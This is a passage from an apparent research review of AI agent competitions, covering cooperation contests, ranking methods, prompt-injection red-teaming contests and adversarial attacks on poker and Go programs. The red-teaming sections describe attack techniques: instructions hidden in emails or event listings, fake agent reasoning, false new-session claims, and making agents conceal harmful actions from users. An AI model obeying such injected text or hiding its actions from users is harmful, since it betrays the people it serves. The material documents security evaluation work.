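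Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, asked what the top entries were good at. All five had also co-written the contest report. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social skills it required, such as reciprocity or following conventions, and the analysis used seven of the sixteen labels. For each entry, the researchers estimated an ability at each skill and a "base chance" of doing well when a skill was not required. Their model predicts an entry's score by multiplying seven numbers, one for each skill, using the entry's ability if the scenario requires that skill and its base chance if it does not. For example, an entry with a base chance of 0.9 and an ability of 0.5 at reciprocity has a predicted score of 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48 in a scenario that requires none of the skills and 0.9⁶ × 0.5 ≈ 0.27 in one that requires only reciprocity.

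High-scoring entries had clearly higher base chances, while some low-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. Tešić and colleagues conclude that the leaders probably gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation did not pay. That is plausible, but a high base chance could also mean that an entry was simply better at the games. The labels were also crude. Three applied to exactly the same scenarios, and the labels predicted so little of the score for several entries that the researchers left those entries out of the comparison.

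### The Concordia Contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor contest, held in 2024, which replaced grid worlds with text. Each agent read a description of its situation and wrote what it wanted to do, and a language model acting as game master decided what happened. In the five games, friends chose a pub, merchants haggled over fruit, workers decided whether to strike, two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and reality-show contestants played short games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

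All entries ran on Gemma 2, a small open model from Google with nine billion parameters. Entrants wrote only the code around it, which controlled what the model remembered and which questions it considered before acting. This stopped richer teams from winning by using a better model, but it also limits the results to one small model from 2024. Newer models may cooperate much better.

The contest drew 197 participants, who made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams entered a final agent. The organisers tested each agent as a resident and as a visitor in 14 hidden scenarios, with supplied partners that behaved in familiar human ways, such as helping everyone, refusing to budge, or cooperating only if others did. A few scenarios contained partners that offered no chance to cooperate. The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from the lowest possible score to the highest. Only five entries did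 significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent.

Scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following a convention, or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion most distinguished the best entries from the baseline. The lowest-scoring entries were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour, which is how a group limits free-riding. Several teams also found that their agents' actions did not match their earlier statements.

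These results do not show that unfamiliar partners caused the failures, because nobody reports running the same scenarios with familiar partners. A scenario that requires persuasion may be hard with any partner. Several participants said their agents scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones, but the hidden scenarios also changed the time, the place and the number of players. Any of these changes, or the new partners, could explain the drop.

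Some entrants again tried to gain an advantage by identifying the other agents. One agent could detect copies of itself and cooperate with them, but it came 20th of 26 in the main ranking, counting the baseline. Another team built an agent to manipulate opponents by repeating their stated plans back to them in altered form.

### How the Concordia ranking changed

The main ranking used *Elo* ratings, which began in chess. An agent gains points when it wins and loses them when it loses, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one will beat the other:

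chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

In the first stage, entries played with supplied agents rather than with each other, so a win presumably meant outscoring another entry in the same scenario. The leader, MegaMind, had 1,588 points, which gives it only a 53% chance of beating the fourth-placed entry, cgcal, with 1,564 points, and a 65% chance of beating the baseline, with 1,477.

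Smith and colleagues also used voting rules, which treat each test as a voter that ranks the agents. *Copeland's method* counts how many rivals an agent beats in more than half of the tests. *Ranked pairs* accepts pairwise wins from most to least decisive, skipping any that contradict those already accepted. *Iterative maximal lotteries* finds a mixture of agents that no other agent beats on average, puts those agents at the top, and repeats the process with the rest.

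The five entries with the highest Elo ratings then played a second stage with each other and the baseline. The table gives their places in both stages. In the second stage, all three voting rules produced the same ranking.

| Agent | Stage 1: Elo | Stage 1: Copeland | Stage 1: ranked pairs | Stage 2: Elo | Stage 2: voting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1 | 1 | 1 (tied) | 6 | 4 |
| FluffyAgent | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
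| Super Agent | 3 | 6 | 1 (tied) | 4 | 5 |
| cgcal | 4 | 2 (tied) | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 16 | 14 (tied) | 14 | 5 | 6 |

MegaMind beat all 25 other entries under Copeland scoring when its partners were agents supplied by the organisers. When its partners were other entries, it ranked last by Elo, behind the baseline. Its designers built it to choose whichever of several "expert" personalities would best counter its opponents. This approach may have worked better with the organisers' simple characters than with other teams' agents, but nobody has tested this explanation.

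The choice of method mattered less at the top of the second stage, where cgcal won under all four. But in the first stage, cgcal was eighth by ranked pairs and 13th by an experimental method that counted every run separately. Only the top five advanced, so under either of those methods it would not have reached the second stage.

Elo and the voting rules can disagree because Copeland's method doesn't count the size of a win. An agent that narrowly beats two rivals and loses heavily to three others gets two wins under Copeland's method, while its Elo rating also reflects how heavily it lost. This may be why MegaMind came fourth by one measure and last by the other.

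### When wins form a cycle

Any single ranking becomes misleading if agent A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If each agent wins 80% of its games against one rival and 20% against the other, all three average 50%. Elo then gives them the same rating and predicts that each has a 50% chance of winning any match, which is wrong for every pair.

Now suppose another team enters an exact copy of B.

| Agent | Win rates against its three rivals | Average |
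|---|---|---|
| A | 80% against each B, 20% against C | 60% |
| Each B | 20% against A, 80% against C, 50% against its copy | 50% |
| C | 80% against A, 20% against each B | 40% |

A now comes first and C last, although C still beats A four times out of five. None of the three agents has changed, and A ranks higher only because the field contains more of the agents it beats.

*Nash averaging*, one of the methods that Tešić and colleagues review, avoids this problem. It treats the choice of agent as a game and finds an equilibrium, a mixture of agents against which no agent wins more than half the time. Before the copy is added, each agent has a weight of one third. Afterwards, A and C keep their thirds and the two Bs share the remaining third. All the agents tie, which is accurate but doesn't help organisers who need a winner. For a contest meant to find failures, the full table of who beats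 whom is more useful, because it shows that A has a weakness that C can exploit.

The six agents in Concordia's second stage had Copeland scores of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so each one beat every agent below it, and cycles do not explain the result. The order changed between the stages because the partners changed, or partly by chance, since the ratings were close.

### MOASEI and changing conditions

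In the MOASEI competitions the number of agents and tasks changes during a game. Firefighters run out of water and drop out, new fires start, network defenders lose their connection, and passengers appear without warning. Simple rules did well, as the best entry and the best baseline in each track show:

| Track | Best entry | Best simple baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Wildfire, 2025 (total reward) | 11.41 | 11.35, always fighting the smallest fire |
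| Cybersecurity, 2025 (total reward) | 1,516 | 1,374, always patching the least damaged machine |
| Ride-sharing, 2026 (average trips completed) | 13.62 | 15.38, a greedy rule |

Patino and colleagues report that neither of the 2025 differences was statistically significant. Two wildfire entries, which used different kinds of neural network, tied with the smallest-fire rule. A third, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the firefighters' strategy after seeing the results, scored below that rule in two of the hidden configurations and crashed in the third configuration, where conditions changed most. The crash came from a defect in the agent, which the hidden configuration revealed without any unfamiliar partner. In the cybersecurity track, the only entry patched machines less often and spent more time checking their condition than the rule-based baselines did.

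Turnout fell further in 2026. Patino, Billings and colleagues (2026) report in *Second MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2026* that eight teams registered but only one submitted an entry, so there was no variety among entries to judge. The entry planned routes for all the drivers and replanned whenever a new passenger appeared. It completed more trips than rules that served passengers in order of arrival, but fewer than greedy rules. Its passengers waited about as long as those under the greedy rules but spent almost three times as long in the car. The organisers write that the event does not support broad conclusions about which methods work best.

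After the first MOASEI event, the organisers planned to have ride-sharing entries compete directly for the same passengers. So far MOASEI has tested how agents cope with changing conditions and with the organisers' own attackers, but has not run independently built entries together.

### The organisers choose the partners

Using a background population of supplied agents seems to lose the main advantage of an open competition, because the organisers choose each entry's partners. Concordia's designers based their supplied agents on their own intuitions about how people behave, and they probably would not have thought of a strategy like FreeAgent's selective blocking in the supply-chain game. The Melting Pot organisers also suspect that their hidden scenarios were too similar to the public ones, which would have let teams that had studied the supplied agents' code know roughly what to expect.

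Agents supplied by the organizers can reveal behavior that a field of entrants would not. Entrants who want to win are unlikely to submit an agent that does nothing or one that cooperates unconditionally. Without such agents, the Melting Pot Contest could not have shown how its leading entries treated players that posed no threat.

Organisers can also add outsiders' agents to the background population. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) proposes updating that population with newer agents as learning methods improve. Concordia's second stage used the entries themselves as partners, and MegaMind's fall shows how much the change in partners can matter.

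However, only five entries reached that stage, all chosen for how well they did with the organisers' agents. An entry that worked badly with those agents but well with other teams' agents would have been eliminated before anyone could see this. Smith and colleagues have released the entries' code, so other researchers could still run the missing matches.

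## What do contests in which people attack AI agents find?

Gray Swan, an AI security company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, has held several contests on an online platform called the Arena, in which outsiders attack developers' agents. The organisers give each agent a job, simulated tools and a written policy, and give participants a goal that would break the policy. Participants write a message, see how the agent responds, then revise the message and try again. A judge, usually a program or a language model, decides whether each claimed success is real, and confirmed successes count towards prize money.

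*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that worked as a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients. Its policy allowed it to look up only the patient it was talking to, and participants had to make it reveal another patient's record.

Participants can also attack without talking to the agent. An *indirect prompt injection* is an instruction hidden in material that an agent reads and wrongly obeys. In another scenario, a user asked a calendar assistant to find something to do at the weekend, and the assistant searched for local events. The participant could write the description of one event, and had to use it to make the assistant delete all the user's appointments for 2025.

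### How small success rates add up

The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. If 5 attempts in 1,000 succeed, the rate is 0.5%. That sounds safe, but an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

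The table shows the result of this formula for 0.5% and 8.5%, the lowest and highest rates among the models in a Gray Swan contest reported in 2026.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success at 0.5% | At 8.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 58.9% |
| 100 | 39.4% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula is only a guide. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), a secondary report, gives results from a benchmark of 1,130 saved attacks. Against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 0.2% of single attempts succeeded, and 2.0% of series of 15 attempts succeeded at least once. The formula predicts 3.0% for a series of 15. The observed rate is lower probably because attacks failed every time in some scenarios and succeeded repeatedly in others. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate over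 15 attempts was 20.0%. A live attacker who learns from each failure could do better than a series of saved attacks.

### The 2025 challenge

Gray Swan ran its agent red-teaming challenge from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sponsored it along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models from eight companies in 44 scenarios. Judges confirmed more than 62,000 policy violations. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes, awarded for the number of successes, speed, and being first to break a model.

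Participants made every model commit every type of violation the organisers had listed. Zou and colleagues reported an average success rate of 12.7% per user session, which can include many attempts. Calculated per attempt, the rate is about 3.4%. Success rates from different contests are therefore comparable only if the organisers measured success in the same way.

Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. The difference was largest for forbidden actions, such as deleting data, where indirect attacks succeeded 36.8% of the time and direct ones 4.2%. Some of the difference may come from the tasks, since each example scenario the organisers published calls for only one kind of attack.

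Attackers commonly imitated the agent's own instructions, wrote fake private reasoning in which the agent had already decided that the action was acceptable, or falsely claimed that a new session had begun. These methods all exploit a language model's tendency to mistake the text it is working on for instructions.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their policies in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten, most models broke them in nearly all scenarios. These attacks had all worked before, so the figures measure what someone with a stock of known attacks can do, not how hard it is to find a new one.

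Attacks that beat the more resistant models also tended to work on the others, and models from the same developer shared weaknesses. One attack message, with only the task changed, succeeded in 58% of the scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

Larger models did not reliably resist attacks better. GPT-4.5 is about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scores higher on capability tests, but it was not correspondingly harder to break. More capable models were slightly more resistant overall, with many exceptions. Longer reasoning before answering helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet a little and OpenAI's o3-mini hardly at all.

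### The 2026 follow-ups

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a second contest, which allowed only indirect attacks. Attackers usually had to make the agent not only take a harmful action but also leave no sign of it in its final reply to the user. In one scenario, the agent had to mark an email about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded.

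The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main contest, and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. Claude Opus 4.5 may still be vulnerable in the other 24. It received about 12,000 attempts, or about 324 per scenario if spread evenly. An attack that works 0.9% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of failing 324 times in a row.

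Successful attacks accumulated at a roughly steady rate against every model, so participants had not run out of them by the end. The scenarios favoured the attackers, who could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to cause. The organisers also asked developers to switch off any separate filters, and ran most models without extended reasoning. But each attack had only one chance to succeed and could not be adapted to the agent's reply. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message, not as a forecast of real attacks.

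The link between ability and resistance was again weak. Across models, the correlation between the attack success rate and scores on a test of graduate-level science was −0.31, which is not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on that test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, the success rate did fall as capability rose, from 1.3% to 1.0% to 0.5%. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training mattered more than its general ability.

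The researchers also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, though they worked 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical messages telling the agent it was inside a simulation, and together they succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

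Developers have since made their models much harder to break. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that when the Arena opened in 2024, clever participants could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day. In October 2026 Gray Swan announced IPI Black, its largest contest so far, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The contest adds new scenarios each week until 2 November. Participants work in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to prevent real damage. A person must be in charge of each agent, and anyone who ignores an agent that starts misbehaving can be banned.

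Models still differ widely in how often attackers manipulate them. On 1 December Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that includes a test of indirect prompt injection. The rates ran from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë*, an Albanian news report. Gray Swan says it funds its public tests and controls what it publishes, but it also works for several of the developers it ranks.

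### An attack on a defended system

Gray Swan's second contest tested models without outside protection, but companies often add separate defences. LLMail-Inject, a contest that Microsoft researchers ran with several partners, tested models with such defences in place (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025). Participants could send one email to a simulated assistant that read a user's emails, and they tried to make it send a message the user had not asked for. In the hardest setting, that message had to contain a confidential profit forecast from another email.

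The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025, with 292 teams and 370,724 submissions. Participants knew in general terms which defence they faced but could not see the assistant's replies. To succeed, an email had to appear in the assistant's search, get past the defences, and make the assistant take exactly the right action. Fewer than 1% of submissions did all three.

Emails that got past the defences were less likely to persuade the assistant. About 180,000 emails escaped detection, and 4% of them made the assistant use its email tool, compared with nearly 19% of the 183,000 that the defences caught. An email that gives a clear order is more likely to control the assistant but is also easier to detect.

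Some teams tried the same task hundreds of times, which lowered the success rate per attempt even if they eventually solved it. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also calculated a *team success rate*, the share of teams attempting a task that solved it at least once. The table gives this rate for the profit-forecast task against GPT-4o-mini. It also gives the average number of submissions, across all tasks, that successful teams made before their first success.

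| Defence | Team success rate | Submissions before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Program that classifies the email's text | 60.0% | 89 |
| Formatting that marks outside text as data | 52.9% | not reported |
| Check for changes in the model's internal activity | 44.0% | 159 |
| Second language model acting as a judge | 31.8% | 506 |
| All of these together | 16.6% | not reported |

The submission counts leave out teams that never succeeded, so they understate the difficulty. They also vary a lot from team to team.

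In spring 2025 the organisers strengthened the defences and ran a second phase. None of its 90,916 submissions beat GPT-4o-mini with every defence in place. The organisers had changed several defences at once, so they could not tell which change was responsible.

The saved attacks remained useful after the contest. When the researchers replayed them without the detection defences, 58% worked on GPT-4o and 22.8% on GPT-5. They also worked 32% of the time on a Meta model trained to resist prompt injection, although standard tests had measured a success rate below 5% on that model. The researchers then had a language model write 500 new attacks based on the contestants' techniques, and 10 of these succeeded against the newer GPT-5.2.

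### What broad recruitment adds

Many successful emails in LLMail-Inject looked like ordinary office correspondence, such as a colleague asking for a favour. Classifiers that used only the text caught only 60% to 68% of the first-phase emails that had triggered the tool, partly because real emails also contain many instructions. Standard benchmarks mostly use a few fixed templates, which a classifier can learn to recognise, whereas one method of grouping the contest's 208,095 distinct messages by similarity left 92,615 of them ungrouped.

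Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, argue for recruiting the public. They say that in-house teams often know too much about the system, use the developer's own list of harms, and come from too narrow a range of backgrounds. They review three public exercises from 2024:

- The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence opened an online event to any adult living in the United States. The 457 people who enrolled tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser make mistakes, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers.
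- Some of the top scorers then attacked office software from four companies in person at a cybersecurity conference.
- Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran an exercise on bias across nine countries and languages.

The Singapore exercise best supports broad recruitment, because recognising a slur or stereotype often takes someone who knows the language and the place. The American organisers used an open event to find skilled people for a smaller one, so they didn't need to know beforehand who would be good at it. But Kennedy and colleagues don't report how many flaws each exercise found or compare the exercises with an in-house team. Several of them work for the organisations that ran the exercises.

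Gray Swan's experience supports recruiting widely, though a few people produce much of what the contests find. Its best early participant was a Melbourne lawyer, whom a developer hiring security engineers would probably have overlooked. However, Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacks on agents now take more technical skill and that fewer people are able and willing to make them. The company says its community has more than 23,000 members, but that figure doesn't show how many could break a current model. Automated attackers may do more of this work. OpenAI's GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios in a copy of Gray Swan's contest, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026).

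### Duplicates, judging errors and disclosure

Participants reuse attacks that work, so a large number of successful attacks can include few distinct ones. Dziemian and colleagues removed identical attacks on the same model and scenario, but a copy with one changed character would still count as a separate attack. In the second phase of LLMail-Inject, the organisers blocked attacks from the first phase and close rewordings of them, so teams had to find new ones.

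Duplicate attacks also matter when developers train models on the results. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with two automated attack programs. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282, but the model trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. New attacks succeeded against it up to 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the other model. The researchers think the first program had mostly reworded a few tricks. The experiment used only 40 test tasks, but the same pattern appeared in three of four setups.

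A program can easily check whether an agent took a particular action, such as editing a record belonging to the wrong user. Judging what an agent wrote is harder. In the 2025 challenge, three language models voted on such cases, and participants who disagreed could appeal to a stronger model and then to a person at AISI.

Participants can appeal when the judge misses a success, but they have no reason to appeal when it credits them with one they did not deserve. Zou and colleagues read a sample of submissions and found several undeserved successes. In one task, participants had to make an agent write in French, which its policy forbade. One participant had it repeat a single French word, which looks almost English, until the text was long enough to pass. In another, they had to make an agent knowingly overcharge for insulin. A participant convinced the agent that the vials were ten times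 as concentrated as they were, so it thought the price was fair. These are rule flaws like those in the trading games, and the total of 62,000 violations probably includes some of these undeserved successes.

Another error comes from testing each attack only once. Language models do not always give the same answer, and many attacks in the second Gray Swan contest failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model.

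Organisers also have to decide who may see the attacks. Gray Swan gave each developer in the second contest the attacks on its own models and on models that anyone can download. It gave the full set to AISI and AISI's US counterpart. It published the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen that had not worked on any of the commercial models. Restricting access makes misuse harder, but it also prevents most outside researchers from checking the results. Microsoft's team published its whole collection of attacks, as it had told participants it would, but it could not release one of its commercial defences.

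The attacks also have commercial value. Gray Swan uses contest data to train one program that attacks its customers' systems and another that protects them, according to *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, an article in a regional edition of Forbes. Developers also buy this kind of material. Reflection AI says in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it trained its model partly on prompt injection tasks from Gray Swan.

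### What they can show about groups of agents

None of these contests had several agents cooperating or competing with each other. In almost every case, one person or team attacked one agent. LLMail-Inject came a little closer because, in some tasks, a second language model screened the email, so a team had to deceive one model while instructing another. The 2025 negotiation contest at MIT came closer still, since some entries tried to manipulate the models they were bargaining with. Attack contests cannot reveal miscoordination or collusion, which require at least two agents with choices to make.

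The contest results are relevant when one agent reads another's output. Suppose a research agent reads web pages and reports to a purchasing agent. If someone hides an instruction in a page and the research agent copies it into its report, the purchasing agent faces an indirect prompt injection from a source it has reason to trust. The contest results apply directly to the research agent's reading of the page. The requirement to hide the attack matters for the purchasing agent, which sees only the final report, just as the users in Gray Swan's scenarios saw only the final reply.

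The replay results suggest that one message could compromise a group of agents even if each runs on a different model. Suppose five such agents read the same page, which contains an attack that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5. The lowest success rate that Dziemian and colleagues found for such attacks was 44%. At that rate, the chance that at least one agent obeys is 1 − 0.56⁵, or about 94%, if the agents fail independently. Using different models therefore gives little protection against attacks that strong, but it helps more against attacks that work only on weak models, because a resistant agent in the group may refuse to act on them.

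An agent usually rewrites what it has read before passing it on, so a hidden instruction might be lost. Abdelnabi and colleagues provide a little evidence on this from a test in which a language model rewrote successful attack emails for two new goals, uploading a file and deleting calendar entries. The new versions worked on GPT-4o 28% and 45% of the time. But the model had been asked to keep the attack working, which an agent summarising a web page wouldn't be trying to do. Both Gray Swan papers cite research on instructions that copy themselves from one agent to the next, but none of the contests tested whether an instruction could spread this way.

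## How hard do competitors push against each other and against the rules?

Participants in an attack contest earn money by making an agent fail. When the entries play each other, entrants usually win by outranking other teams, so they have a reason to look for a failure only if finding it would improve their rank.

### What a ranking rewards

Suppose a team in a trading contest finds a simulator fault that takes 500 points a game from every agent, whatever the agent does. It also finds an unusual way of bidding that earns an agent 500 points a game if no other agent uses it. The team gains nothing by investigating the fault, because the fault doesn't change the rankings. The unusual bid could win the event, so the team will work on that and keep it secret, because rivals could copy or block it.

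Observers learn less from a competition when teams keep their tactics secret. The Michigan team held back its blocking order until the second day of the 2003 semifinals, which left few games in which anyone could study the effects. Published logs give teams more reason to wait, since every rival can read about a trick used in an early round.

Entrants also prepare for the opponents they expect to meet rather than for the worst possible one. Stone and colleagues considered computing an equilibrium strategy for ATTac-2001 but decided against it because the game was too complex and they expected their rivals not to play optimally. They reasoned that they could gain more by tuning the agent to what those rivals had done in earlier rounds. In a round robin of 21 entries, a strategy designed to beat the strongest rival helps in only one of a team's 20 matches. A team does better by tuning its agent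 against typical entries, so the strongest entry may never face an opponent designed to beat it.

Teams also tend to stop looking for flaws in the rules early. Ahlbrecht and colleagues concluded from their cow-herding game that teams take "the path of least resistance", and that organisers have to enforce the behaviour they want because rewarding it is not enough. A team that can win that game by pushing one cow at a time has no reason to look for another weakness in the rules.

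### An event winner that one opponent always beats

Nine programs enter a rock-paper-scissors contest. One always plays rock, six always play scissors and two always play paper. Each program plays every other program once and scores +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

| Entry | Points against rock | Points against scissors | Points against paper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | – | +6 | −2 | +4 |
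| Each scissors | −1 | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| Each paper | +1 | −6 | 0 | −5 |

Rock wins the event comfortably, although it loses to paper every time. The two paper entries finish last, so the result doesn't encourage future entrants to submit paper, the only strategy that exposes rock's weakness.

Exploitability measures this weakness. For a strategy *σ* in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, it is

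exploitability(*σ*) = max over *b* of *u*(*b*, *σ*) − *v*

Here *u*(*b*, *σ*) is the average payoff that an opponent playing *b* gets against *σ*, and *v* is what that opponent would get if both sides played optimally. In rock-paper-scissors, *v* is 0. The best reply to constant rock is paper, which earns 1 per game, so rock's exploitability is 1, the highest possible. A program that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each has an exploitability of 0.25, because the best reply is still paper, which earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per game.

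A program that chooses each move with probability one third has an exploitability of 0, because no opponent can beat it on average. If it joined the contest, it would average 0 points and finish eighth of ten, behind rock and all six scissors. Exploitability and ranking therefore measure different things, and an entrant who wants the prize should care about the ranking.

Nobody can find the best reply to a program in a game as large as Go or full poker. But the average payoff of any actual opponent is a lower bound on the program's exploitability. If an opponent wins 0.25 per game on average, the program's exploitability is at least 0.25. Researchers have used this bound to test programs that had looked very strong in ordinary play.

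### Top poker programs against a simple opponent

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested leading entries from the Annual Computer Poker Competition at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player holds two private cards, five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting, and players may bet any number of chips they have left. Before each hand, one player must put in a fixed bet called the big blind, and the other must put in half as much. Researchers report results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, so a player that folds every hand alternates between losing 1,000 and 500, an average loss of 750.

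The game has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, so the best programs solved a smaller version of it. They treated similar hands as identical, allowed only a few bet sizes, and computed an approximate equilibrium for this smaller version. During play, they matched each real situation to the closest one in the smaller version.

Lisý and Bowling's opponent, which they call *local best response*, starts by assuming that the program is equally likely to hold any of the possible pairs of cards. Each time the program acts, the method asks how likely the program would have been to do that with each pair, and updates the probabilities. It then chooses the action that earns the most on average, on the assumption that nobody bets again afterwards. When there is nothing to call, the expected gain from a bet is

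*f* × pot + (1 − *f*) × [*w* × (pot + bet) − (1 − *w*) × bet]

where *f* is the chance that the program folds and *w* is the chance of winning if it doesn't. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and the method has a 25% chance of winning if it checks, which is worth 25 chips. If a bet of 100 would make the program fold half the time, and the method would win 20% of the remaining hands, the bet is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (0.2 × 200 − 0.8 × 100) = 30 chips. It bets, although it probably has the worse hand.

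The method played 100,000 hands against each program under several restrictions on how it could bet. The table shows its winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Program | Method may only call or fold | Method's best result |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean, 2013 | 1,048 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean, 2014 | 721 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot, second in 2016 | 522 | 4,020 |
| Act1, third in 2016 | 407 | 3,302 |

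Allowing for chance, an opponent could win more than 3.18 big blinds per hand from every poker program tested, over four times what the program would lose by folding every hand. Yet the winning margin in each match among the top three programs of 2016 was less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition, although Act1 was harder to exploit.

Most of the weakness came from treating similar hands as identical. The method won heavily even when it could bet only the size of the pot or everything it had, two bets the programs had almost certainly planned for. Lisý and Bowling expected the 2016 winner, Baby Tartanian8, to be highly exploitable because its developers had simplified its strategy to fit the competition's limit on disk space. They did not test it because the developers could not supply it in time.

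These figures overstate what a rival could have won at the event, because the method could ask each program what it would do with every possible hand. They may also understate exploitability, since a better opponent could win more. Another program did not group hands but allowed few bet sizes. When the method kept to those sizes, it lost 536 to this program, although a full calculation showed that the best reply would win 90. With a wider choice of bets it won 2,403, so a failed attack is weak evidence that a program is safe.

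### Opponents trained to beat Go programs

Go programs looked like a harder target because they play far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by training a new program entirely on games against frozen copies of it. The new program learned only from its own moves, and when it planned ahead it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones as it improved. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights.

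The first opponent that researchers trained against the Go program KataGo won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without look-ahead. Training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the computer scoring rules. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, the opponent lost all 1,000 games.

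Repeating the training against the corrected program exposed a different weakness. The new opponent got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the end, and often changed its estimate just one move before the capture. The opponent won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which already makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. With ten million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

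The opponent plays Go badly. It beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat it, as in the rock-paper-scissors example. It would probably finish near the bottom of a tournament of ordinary Go programs. Training it took 2,223 GPU-days, or about six years of computing on a single graphics processor. An entrant has little reason to use that much computing on a program that can beat only one kind of rival.

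People had played against KataGo and used it for analysis since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either weakness before their work. Once the ring attack had been found, it was easy to copy. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo program online, without a computer's help.

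### What the defences achieved

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original opponent then won none of 50 games against a version released in May 2023. But after the researchers trained the opponent for another 1,155 processor-days, it won 47% of 400 games against that version when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

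In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. In the first of these others, they ran nine rounds in which a defender learned to beat the latest attacker and a new attacker then learned to beat the defender. In the second, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which builds up its view of the board from local patterns, with a vision transformer, which does not, to find out whether the older design caused the weakness.

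| Defence | Positions the defender examined per move | Wins for the newly trained opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

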